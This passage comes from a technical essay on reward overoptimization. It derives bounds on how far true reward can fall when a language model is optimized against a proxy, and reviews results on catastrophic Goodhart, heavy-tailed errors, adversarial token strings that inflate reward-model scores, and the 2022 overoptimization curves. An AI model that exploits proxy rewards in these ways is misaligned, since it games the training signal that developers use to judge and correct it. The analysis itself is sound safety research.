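Using a hundred times more prompts removes most of the sampling error but doesn't reduce the reward shift term. Tang and colleagues note that the clipping term doesn't vanish with more data either. But if clipping of high log-ratios matters much, the reward shift term is probably already too large to be useful. An answer with a log-ratio above 10 is more than 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. If 1% of answers had such log-ratios, C would be at least 15, and the reward shift term would exceed 1, the whole range of the reward.

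C is also at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the output KL from the distribution that supplied the labels, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With ε = 0.1, the reward shift term reaches 1 by the time the output KL is 4.6 nats. A small KL does not guarantee a small C, because C depends on the squared density ratios, while KL averages only their logarithms.

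### How far better methods can reduce the shift

A better optimization method can't remove this dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that any method that uses only the base model and the reward model will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least √A · ε / 4, where A ≥ 16 is an upper bound on the better policy's average density ratio. If A is 100 and ε is 0.1, that shortfall is at least 0.25. The paper also proposes a method that penalizes the average density ratio instead of KL, and proves that its guarantee matches this limit up to constants and lesser factors.

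New labels can reduce the shift. The coefficient C measures distance from the answers that people labeled, which need not come from the model that training started with. If a developer collects comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrains the reward model, C falls back toward 1, though it rises again as optimization continues. Tang and colleagues recommend something similar but don't derive how many labels to collect. C also includes changes in the prompts, so if the new prompts contribute a factor of 2 and the new policy a factor of 3.2, C can be as high as 6.4.

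The error ε is hard to measure, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons. They also prove that the loss of expected true reward can be large even if a reward model seldom picks the wrong answer from a pair. A developer who wants a limit on expected harm would therefore need some direct measurements of V.

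A reward model can also learn from formal verification tools instead of people. *VeriBound* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound for such models when they score each step of a solution. How well one generalizes to other tasks depends on how accurate the verification is and how different the tasks are, and collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't change either.

### Subtracting a limit on the proxy error

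If a designer knows how much the proxy could overrate each action, the simplest response is to subtract that amount before optimizing. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, develop this idea for medical treatment rules. Their method, PROWL, requires a certificate c for each case such that the true reward V is at least U − c. It then learns from the certified reward, which is the larger of U − c and zero.

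Suppose one treatment has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a certificate of 0.3, and another has a proxy reward of 0.7 and a certificate of 0.05. Subtracting the certificates gives certified rewards of 0.5 and 0.65, so the second treatment now ranks higher. No choice of temperature could have reversed the order. If both certificates were 0.1, the guaranteed value would fall but the order would stay the same.

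PROWL then applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the certified reward. For data from a trial that assigned two treatments with equal probability, the true value of a rule drawn from Q is at least its average certified reward on the data minus

3 · (λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ)

This is three times the gap in Catoni's bound because each patient received only one of the treatments, and the method for estimating what the other would have done produces values between −1 and 2. With 10,000 patients, a parameter KL of 5 nats and λ = 800, the gap is 0.06. The Gibbs distribution over treatment rules gives the best guarantee. The certificate covers systematic error and the PAC-Bayes gap covers sampling error, so adding patients shrinks only the gap.

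Ishikawa and Tamano tested the method on a trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. Their proxy reward weighted survival at 0.60, avoiding dialysis at 0.25 and avoiding further kidney damage at 0.15. The certificate covered disagreement about these weights, which could vary by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively. For example, a patient who survived without dialysis but had further kidney damage had a proxy reward of 0.85 and a certified reward of 0.80.

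The certificate made little difference to the average certified reward, which was 0.904 with PROWL, 0.904 with the same method without certificates and 0.905 if doctors never received an alert, with standard errors of 0.001. PROWL lost less true value than standard methods in simulations where the proxy reward was too high for particular treatments of vulnerable patients, but the certificates in those simulations were correct by construction.

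In practice, obtaining a valid certificate is the hard part. A designer can learn one from separate data, but this lowers the overall confidence. If the certificate and the bound each hold with 95% confidence, they hold together with about 90% confidence. If the certificate is valid but very loose, most certified rewards fall toward zero and the method can no longer distinguish good rules from bad ones.

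PROWL also needs every treatment to be reasonably common in the data. When each has a probability of one half, no rule can make a treatment more than twice as likely as it was in the trial. If the least likely treatment has probability p, the factor of 3 becomes 2/p − 1. A language model gives any particular long answer such a low probability that the formula would guarantee nothing.

### Choosing q from a generalization bound

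A generalization bound can also determine how hard a quantilizer should optimize. In one proposal, the system learns a probability distribution over the true value of each plan. A generalization bound limits how poorly this distribution predicts the true values of plans drawn from P. The designer adds a constant to the prediction loss so that it is never negative, because the quantilizer inequality applies only to nonnegative quantities. The inequality then limits the loss on plans drawn from Q to 1/q times the limit for P. The designer picks the distribution Q with the highest expected true reward in the worst case that this limit allows.

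The result is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking because the value estimates there are too uncertain. Whether it does depends on the learned uncertainty, so the designer doesn't have to guess.

A simpler version shows how q depends on the amount of data. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P, and the proxy never overrates an action by more than 1. The designer measures the true reward of n actions drawn from P and finds an average overrating of 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average overrating k under P is at most 0.001 + √(log 20/(2n)) with 95% confidence. The best q for a given k is √(2k), as in the earlier example.

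| Actions tested | Limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Testing more actions justifies harder optimization, meaning a smaller q, but it doesn't reduce the proxy's average overrating. With an average overrating of 0.001, q should not go below 0.04 however many actions the designer tests.

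Bounds from learning theory can be several times larger than the actual error, which makes the system more cautious than necessary. If the bound on k is nine times too high, q will be three times too high. The table also assumes that the proxy overrates no action by more than 1. If it could overrate an action by 1,000, 10,000 tests would only show that k is below about 12, and no amount of optimization would have a useful guarantee.

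### When the error repeats on every sample

Some proxies are wrong in the same way each time. In the database tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query, which a wrong query can do by coincidence. Their bound limits how often the student will fail this check on new tasks, and it would still hold if the student had learned to write wrong queries that pass. A larger sample would only make the designer more certain of the pass rate.

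For an error of this kind, the designer has to apply the change-of-measure inequality to outputs. If the proxy error always lies in an interval of length M, its average can exceed its average under P by at most M√(KL/2), where KL is the output KL. This limit doesn't depend on the sample size n. It is M/10 at 0.02 nats, M/2 at 0.5 nats, and M at 2 nats. Two errors in an interval of length M can't differ by more than M, so the bound gives no information beyond 2 nats.

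The corresponding PAC-Bayes bound for losses in an interval of length M is M√((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)). The bound for systematic error is the same formula with n = 1 and no confidence term. With 10,000 independent samples, the PAC-Bayes bound doesn't reach M until the KL between the parameter distributions is almost 20,000 nats. A KL that is negligible in a learning problem can therefore be far too large when the proxy is wrong.

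Modest optimization is enough to reach an output KL of 2 nats. Keeping the best of 20 answers gives about 2.0 nats, and a 0.1-quantilizer gives 2.3. KL also adds up over the words of an answer, so if a language model's distribution over each word shifts by an average KL of only 0.01 nats, a 200-word answer has an output KL of 2 nats.

A sharper inequality for bounded errors replaces √(KL/2) with √(1 − exp(−KL)), which never reaches 1, but it still allows an increase of 0.93M at 2 nats and more than 0.99M at 5 nats. As in the three-action example, a limit based only on the range of the error is weak because it has to hold even when large errors are common under the base distribution P. A designer therefore needs to know how often large errors occur under P to get a useful limit on systematic error.

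## What a limit on KL assumes about the size of rare errors

A designer who penalizes the KL divergence of a system's output distribution Q from the base distribution P is making an assumption about how often the proxy reward U has large errors. Maximizing E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P) is equivalent to maximizing worst-case true reward if the errors meet a condition on how often large ones occur under P. If they don't, even a modest KL divergence can allow very large losses.

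### The KL penalty as protection against a worst case

Write e for the proxy error U − V. The condition is

E_P[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1

The change-of-measure inequality with λ = 1/β then limits the average error under any Q to β KL(Q‖P). For every Q, some error reaches this limit. Take e(a) = β log(Q(a)/P(a)). Its exponential moment is the sum of P(a) · Q(a)/P(a), which is 1, and its average under Q is β KL(Q‖P). Therefore

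lowest E_Q[V] over all errors that meet the condition = E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P)

The right side is the soft optimization objective, so the Gibbs distribution has the highest worst-case true reward.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this as a game. The agent chooses Q, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount from each action's reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein et al., 2022) turns the penalty into the condition above and extends the analysis to other divergences and to tasks with many steps.

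At the optimum, the worst-case true reward is the same for every action. The Gibbs formula gives β log(G(a)/P(a)) = U(a) − β log Z, and subtracting this error from U(a) leaves β log Z. In the three-action example at β = 1:

| Action | Proxy reward | Density ratio | Worst-case error | Worst-case true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.02 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 14.9 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

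This gives the agent a reason to choose at random, which it would not have if its beliefs were correct. If the agent always took the third action, the adversary could put an error of 4.61 on that action and leave the agent with a true reward of −1.61.

The value β log Z is a floor on expected true reward, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over P. In the table's worst case, every action has a true reward of 0.30, so P would also average 0.30 and optimizing would gain nothing. Some other errors that meet the condition make optimization harmful. If the proxy underrates the first two actions by 1 and overrates the third by 4.15, the true rewards are 1, 2 and −1.15. The Gibbs distribution then averages 0.86, well above the floor but less than P's 1.07.

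The floor doesn't show how to choose β either. It rises as optimization gets stronger, from 0.15 at β = 3 to 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.5. But fewer errors meet the condition when β is small, and the floor doesn't apply to errors that fail it.

The condition also implies that the average error under P is zero or less. The original error in the example, 8 on the third action and 0 elsewhere, averages 0.08, so it fails the condition at every β. For such errors, the floor drops by β times the logarithm of the exponential moment. At β = 1 the moment is 30.8, which lowers the floor from 0.30 to −3.13, below the true reward of −0.56.

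*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the same mathematics to uncertainty about the reward of a single answer. An adversary can change the believed distribution of the reward r, with a penalty of c per nat of KL divergence. The worst-case average, including the penalty, is −c log E[exp(−r/c)]. If the belief is normal with mean m and variance s², this equals m − s²/(2c). With c = 1, an answer with mean 4 and variance 9 scores −0.5, and one with mean 2 and variance 1 scores 1.5. Because c can change the ranking of answers in this way, its role differs from that of β, and the two need not be equal. If very low rewards are not rare enough, E[exp(−r/c)] is infinite and the worst case is minus infinity.

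### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose one action has a base probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of one million, and all other actions have no hidden cost. The average hidden cost under the base distribution P is 1. A designer limits KL to log 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is the KL of a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%.

If Q takes the disastrous action with probability p and keeps the other actions in proportion, its KL from P is

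p log(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶))

The KL divergence reaches 4.6 nats at p = 0.38, so the KL limit allows the disaster 38% of the time, for an average cost of about 380,000. If the designer instead limits the density ratio to 100, the disaster's probability is at most one in 10,000 and the average cost is at most 100.

The difference arises because KL counts only the logarithm of the density ratio. At p = 0.38 the action has become 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 380,000 is only 12.9. Making the disaster rarer and proportionally more costly widens the gap, even though the average cost under P stays at 1:

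| Base probability | Cost | Highest probability with KL ≤ log 100 | Highest average cost with KL ≤ log 100 | Highest average cost with density ratio ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 750 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 38% | 380,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 25% | 250 million | 100 |

The change-of-measure inequality holds in every row, and with the best λ it gives these costs. But a designer who knows only that the average cost is 1 can't tell which row applies, and the costs have no upper limit across the possible rows.

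These are the worst distributions within the limit, and whether optimization finds them depends on the proxy. The Gibbs distribution moves toward a rare disaster if the proxy gives that disaster a high score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model with K bad outputs, whose total probability ε is small, and one good output that stands for all the good ones. An automated judge wrongly scores the bad outputs above the good one. As in the three-action example, this proxy looks accurate on samples from P, but strong optimization makes bad outputs almost certain.

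Experts could label some outputs to correct the judge before optimization. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, ε is 0.001, each label corrects only the labeled output's score, and optimization is strong enough to produce bad outputs half the time with the uncorrected judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem then implies that 71,000 labels on outputs from the base model are not enough. With 95% probability, the optimized model would still give a bad output at least 11% of the time. About 1,500 labels would be enough if the labeled outputs came from what Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope distribution. This distribution weights each output by the highest probability that optimization could give it under any reward function close enough to the judge. The designer has to assume how close the true reward is to the judge, and they acknowledge that this usually can't be verified.

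### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, which makes its exponential moment infinite for every β. Power laws are an example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on KL gives no protection against heavy tails. If a quantity is heavy-tailed under P, some distribution Q has an average as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. To construct Q, they raise the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t, for any fixed c, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average, because values above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of exceeding t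 under P. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, so that its average under P is 1.5. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under P | Probability under Q | KL (nats) | Average error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
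| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 16.5 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 16.5 |

If the error instead exceeded x with probability exp(−x), the KL of the same construction would approach 10 nats as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has light tails, a limit on KL also limits the average error, which returns to its value under P as KL goes to zero.

Together, these results describe a failure called catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, a KL near zero, and a true reward no better than the base policy's. The result also extends to language models, which produce text one token at a time and receive a reward for the whole text.

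The true reward doesn't collapse in this case, because a light-tailed true reward can't move far when KL is nearly zero. Optimization achieves nothing. The one-in-a-million disaster is a different failure, in which the proxy reward can be ordinary but the true reward is extremely low. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't prevent this disaster, because U − V is still large when V is very low. Bounding the proxy can also create new errors, as in their example of a trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

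The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z is infinite and there is no Gibbs optimum at any β, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think failure is likely if developers adjust the penalty to keep KL at a target. They argue informally that a policy can raise its average proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, so at a fixed KL it scores higher on the proxy if it gives up ordinary quality before any of the exploits.

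*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple selection rule with the same defect. A system draws n answers and returns the highest-scoring one with probability 1/log n, and otherwise returns a random answer. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of at most log n, so this mixture has a KL of at most 1 nat, however large n is. If the proxy reward is pure error and exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), its average is 2 under P. Under the mixture, its average is about 17 when n is a million and 31 when n is a trillion.

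### When light tails are enough

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove a reassuring result. As β goes to zero, the expected true reward grows without limit, provided that V itself has no upper limit. The reason is that exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(e/β). With independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the designer gets the same distribution of V as by optimizing V directly with the same β. (The exponential moments must be finite at every β, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones.)

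They also study a system that samples from P on the condition that U exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer, and raising the threshold makes q smaller. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true reward returns to its base value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, expected true reward grows without limit.

The size of rare errors can matter a lot at realistic levels of selection. If the true reward is standard normal, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 in 8,000 has an expected true reward of about 2.8 when the error is also standard normal, but only 0.15 when the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. For the top one in a million, the figures are 3.5 and 0.03. A high score usually reflects both a good action and a lucky error when errors are normal, but almost always comes from the error alone when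 they follow a power law.

Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails are not enough without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Nearly all of the highest proxy rewards then come from actions with V between −1 and 1, so the expected true reward can't grow beyond 1. They state that it tends to 0, but the limit is 1, because a higher V within that range reaches the same proxy reward with a smaller error. They suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

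### The measured tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

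Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Ordinary selection among the chat model's own texts would raise the average far more at the same KL.

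More recently, Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models also often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study heavy tails, they had to create them artificially, for example by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They also trained a small language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that need not form sensible text. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. But these were scores of the trained model's outputs, and the bounds depend on the tail under the base model.

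A light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't establish them. A reward model might give a catastrophic answer an ordinary score, and that huge error wouldn't be visible in the distribution of scores.

### What each distance requires

Some other measures of how far Q has moved from P need weaker assumptions about the errors than the KL divergence does. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) works out exactly what each divergence requires. A limit on KL gives some limit on how far a quantity's average can shift, in either direction, if and only if the quantity's exponential moment is finite for small positive and negative exponents.

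The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under Q, minus 1. Agrawal and Horel derive a classical inequality for it:

|E_Q[e] − E_P[e]| ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) · variance of e under P)

The chi-squared bound therefore requires only that the errors have finite variance. If the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the variance is 0.75, and a chi-squared divergence of 99 can raise the average error by at most 8.6. No limit on KL would bound that increase. If the probability is instead 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite and the chi-squared bound fails too. The original average is still finite, at 3, so a density ratio of at most 100 keeps the new average at or below 300.

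The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It requires the strongest assumption, because it can limit the shift in an average only if the quantity being averaged is bounded.

To compare these distances on the one-in-a-million disaster, set each limit just high enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.01:

| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster | Highest average cost | What the errors need under P |
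|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.99 | 99% | 990,000 | a known range |
| KL ≤ log 100 | 38% | 380,000 | an exponential moment |
| Chi-squared ≤ 99 | 1% | 10,000 | a variance |
| Density ratio ≤ 100 | 0.01% | 100 | the average of a nonnegative cost |

The Rényi divergence has an order α that sets how heavily it weights large density ratios. It approaches KL as α falls to 1, is a function of chi-squared at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. By Hölder's inequality, a Rényi limit of order α above 1 requires the average of |e|^(α/(α−1)) to be finite. This exponent is 2 at α = 2, 1.5 at α = 3, and close to 1 when α is large.

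The best distribution also depends on which distance is limited. Zhang and colleagues show that, under a Rényi limit, the density ratio is zero below some threshold t and proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) above it. With α = 2, the ratio rises linearly above t. As α grows, it flattens and the distribution approaches a quantilizer. Under a KL limit, the ratio rises exponentially, so extreme scores have much more influence. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for tails such as exp(−√x), but the theorem doesn't cover power laws.

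### Guaranteed improvement from a correlation

The chi-squared divergence can also guarantee an improvement over P, which the worst-case reading of KL does not. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that U and V have a positive correlation r under P. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations under P, their theorem is

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

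Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all true rewards with that correlation:

gain in V ≥ r · (gain in U) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in U)²)

To derive it, write V as r times U plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with U. Shifting U uses up part of the chi-squared divergence, and only what is left can shift the remainder. Both bounds are positive exactly when the squared gain in U exceeds (1 − r²) χ².

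With evenly spread proxy rewards and a correlation of 0.8, quantilizers have these guarantees:

| q | Chi-squared | Gain in U | Lowest gain in V (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Lowest gain in V (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.56 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.71 | −5.32 | −4.51 |

Any q between about 0.14 and 0.86 guarantees an improvement here. If the correlation were 0.5 or less, no quantilizer would guarantee one. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise warn that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general. In tasks with many steps, they apply the theorem to the states and actions that a policy visits, since small changes in each choice can lead to very different states.

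The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of r, and a rare disaster can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose V equals U except on the one-in-a-million action, where V is one million lower. The disaster gives V a standard deviation of about 1,000, so if U has a standard deviation of 1, their true correlation is close to zero. But a designer who checks 10,000 actions from P has a 99% chance of missing the disaster and measuring a correlation of exactly 1.

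### A guarantee with no stopping point

Even when the exponential moment is finite, a KL bound may not show when to stop optimizing. Let the proxy reward be normal under P with standard deviation σ_U. The Gibbs distribution then raises it by exactly σ_U√(2KL). Let the error average zero under P and be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_e, so that it rises by at most σ_e√(2KL). Subtracting the second from the first gives

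guaranteed gain in V = (σ_U − σ_e)√(2KL)

If σ_e is smaller than σ_U, the guarantee keeps growing as KL increases, and the designer should optimize as hard as possible. If σ_e is larger, the guarantee is negative at every KL above zero, and the designer should stay at P. Neither case favors an intermediate amount of optimization. Mroueh similarly finds that a square-root limit on gains in proxy reward carries over to true reward, with an adjustment for how much the proxy overestimates true reward.

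The worst case here is an error that is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward. For instance, if σ_e is half of σ_U, every difference in U is twice the difference in V. The proxy then ranks all actions correctly, so there is no reason to optimize softly.

A stopping point appears when the limit on the error grows faster than the proxy reward. This happened with the quantilizer in the evenly spread example, where U could not exceed 1 but the hidden cost grew as 1/q. It can also happen with an unbounded proxy if the error has a heavier tail. Suppose that σ_U is 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error is either normal or exponential, with the exponential one shifted to average zero. The change-of-measure inequality with the best λ gives:

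| KL (nats) | Guaranteed gain, normal error | Guaranteed gain, exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.91 |
| 11 | 3.8 | 1.95 |
| 18 | 4.8 | 1.78 |
| 32 | 6.4 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 8.0 | −0.80 |

With the exponential error, the guarantee peaks at a KL of about 11 nats and is negative by 50 nats. There would be no guarantee at any KL above zero if the error were heavy-tailed.

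A designer could tell these two errors apart with 10,000 actions from P, because the exponential error would exceed 1 about 25 times and the normal error almost certainly never would. But where the guarantee peaks depends on much rarer errors. At 11 nats, the worst-case distribution has an average error of 2.7, and P produces errors that large only about once in 2.4 million actions. If the tail became heavier beyond the largest sampled error, the guarantee could peak much earlier, and the designer couldn't detect this from the sample.

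## What experiments show as policies move away from the base model

Researchers can test how well KL predicts damage by optimizing a language model against a proxy and measuring true reward as the model moves away from its base. In many of these experiments, true reward rises and then falls. For a single method and proxy, KL predicts true reward well, but two policies at the same KL can have very different true rewards.

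### The 2022 overoptimization curves

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimized language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

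As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy, and b is smaller for larger proxies. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) under the first formula and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL. Under the second formula, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

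These curves average over many questions, and results on single questions are less regular. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, one system answered "A sponge" at n = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 1,000 it described a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000 it described a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

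The researchers did not compute a guarantee, but the change-of-measure inequality can supply one. They scaled the gold scores to variance 1 under the base model, so if those scores are roughly normal, their average can change by at most √(2KL) in either direction, which is 4.5 at 10 nats. A steady rise, a plateau and a steep fall all fit within this range, so the bound does not predict where the average peaks. It does imply that neither formula can hold at every distance, because both eventually fall below −√(2KL).

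### What the fall implies about the errors

Independent normal noise would slow the rise in gold score but never reverse it, so the fall must have another cause. The researchers think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

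Under the Gibbs distribution, a fall in the average true reward V means that its covariance with the proxy reward U has become negative, so among the answers the system now gives, those with higher proxy reward tend to have lower true reward. Kwa and colleagues' result on light tails implies that errors independent of V could not cause this if their exponential moments are finite.

Best-of-n sampling can show a temporary fall even with independent errors, for instance if a few answers receive a large bonus unrelated to their quality. But independent errors can't push expected true reward below its base value, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one. (Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so they may not have followed the Gibbs distribution.)

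The rise and fall also occurs without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula again fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the fall and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers was probably not the whole cause.

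### How much the comparison data can support

The 2022 experiment did not find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, they prove that

gain in V ≤ σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

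where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part comes from the change-of-measure inequality, applied to the true reward. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the designer knows nothing about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed what one would get by picking the best of the relevant answers among those 2M.

With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.2σ, and moving the policy more than 8.7 nats from the base model can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ.

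Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached for any N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95% or 96%.

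These fits had a free intercept and slope, so they tested the shape of the limit but not its numerical value. The experimenters found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would not have.

The theory doesn't predict that true reward will fall. It only limits how much true reward can rise, and the proof that this limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, so if true reward falls in practice, the trained proxy must differ from the ideal one.

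### The same KL with different true rewards

The 2022 experiment already showed that KL is a poor way to compare methods. With reinforcement learning, the gold score took much more KL to peak and then to decline than it did with best-of-n sampling. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can affect them a lot. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL.

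The KL penalty had little effect beyond stopping training earlier. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were not measurably higher, so the extra proxy reward apparently came entirely from errors in the proxy. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

An exact calculation can show why KL is not enough. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs, and changes to its prompt. The paper has no new experiments on language models, but it works through a case with five possible outputs and two proxies:

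| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi represents weight training by the Gibbs distribution and prompt changes by a more restricted family, which can only shift probability along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The same numbers also give the KL of each policy:

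| Proxy | Method | KL (nats) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base distribution | 0 | 0.31 |
| A | Gibbs | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| B | Gibbs | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| A | Gibbs | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| A | Restricted | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| A | Gibbs | 2.66 | 0.40 |

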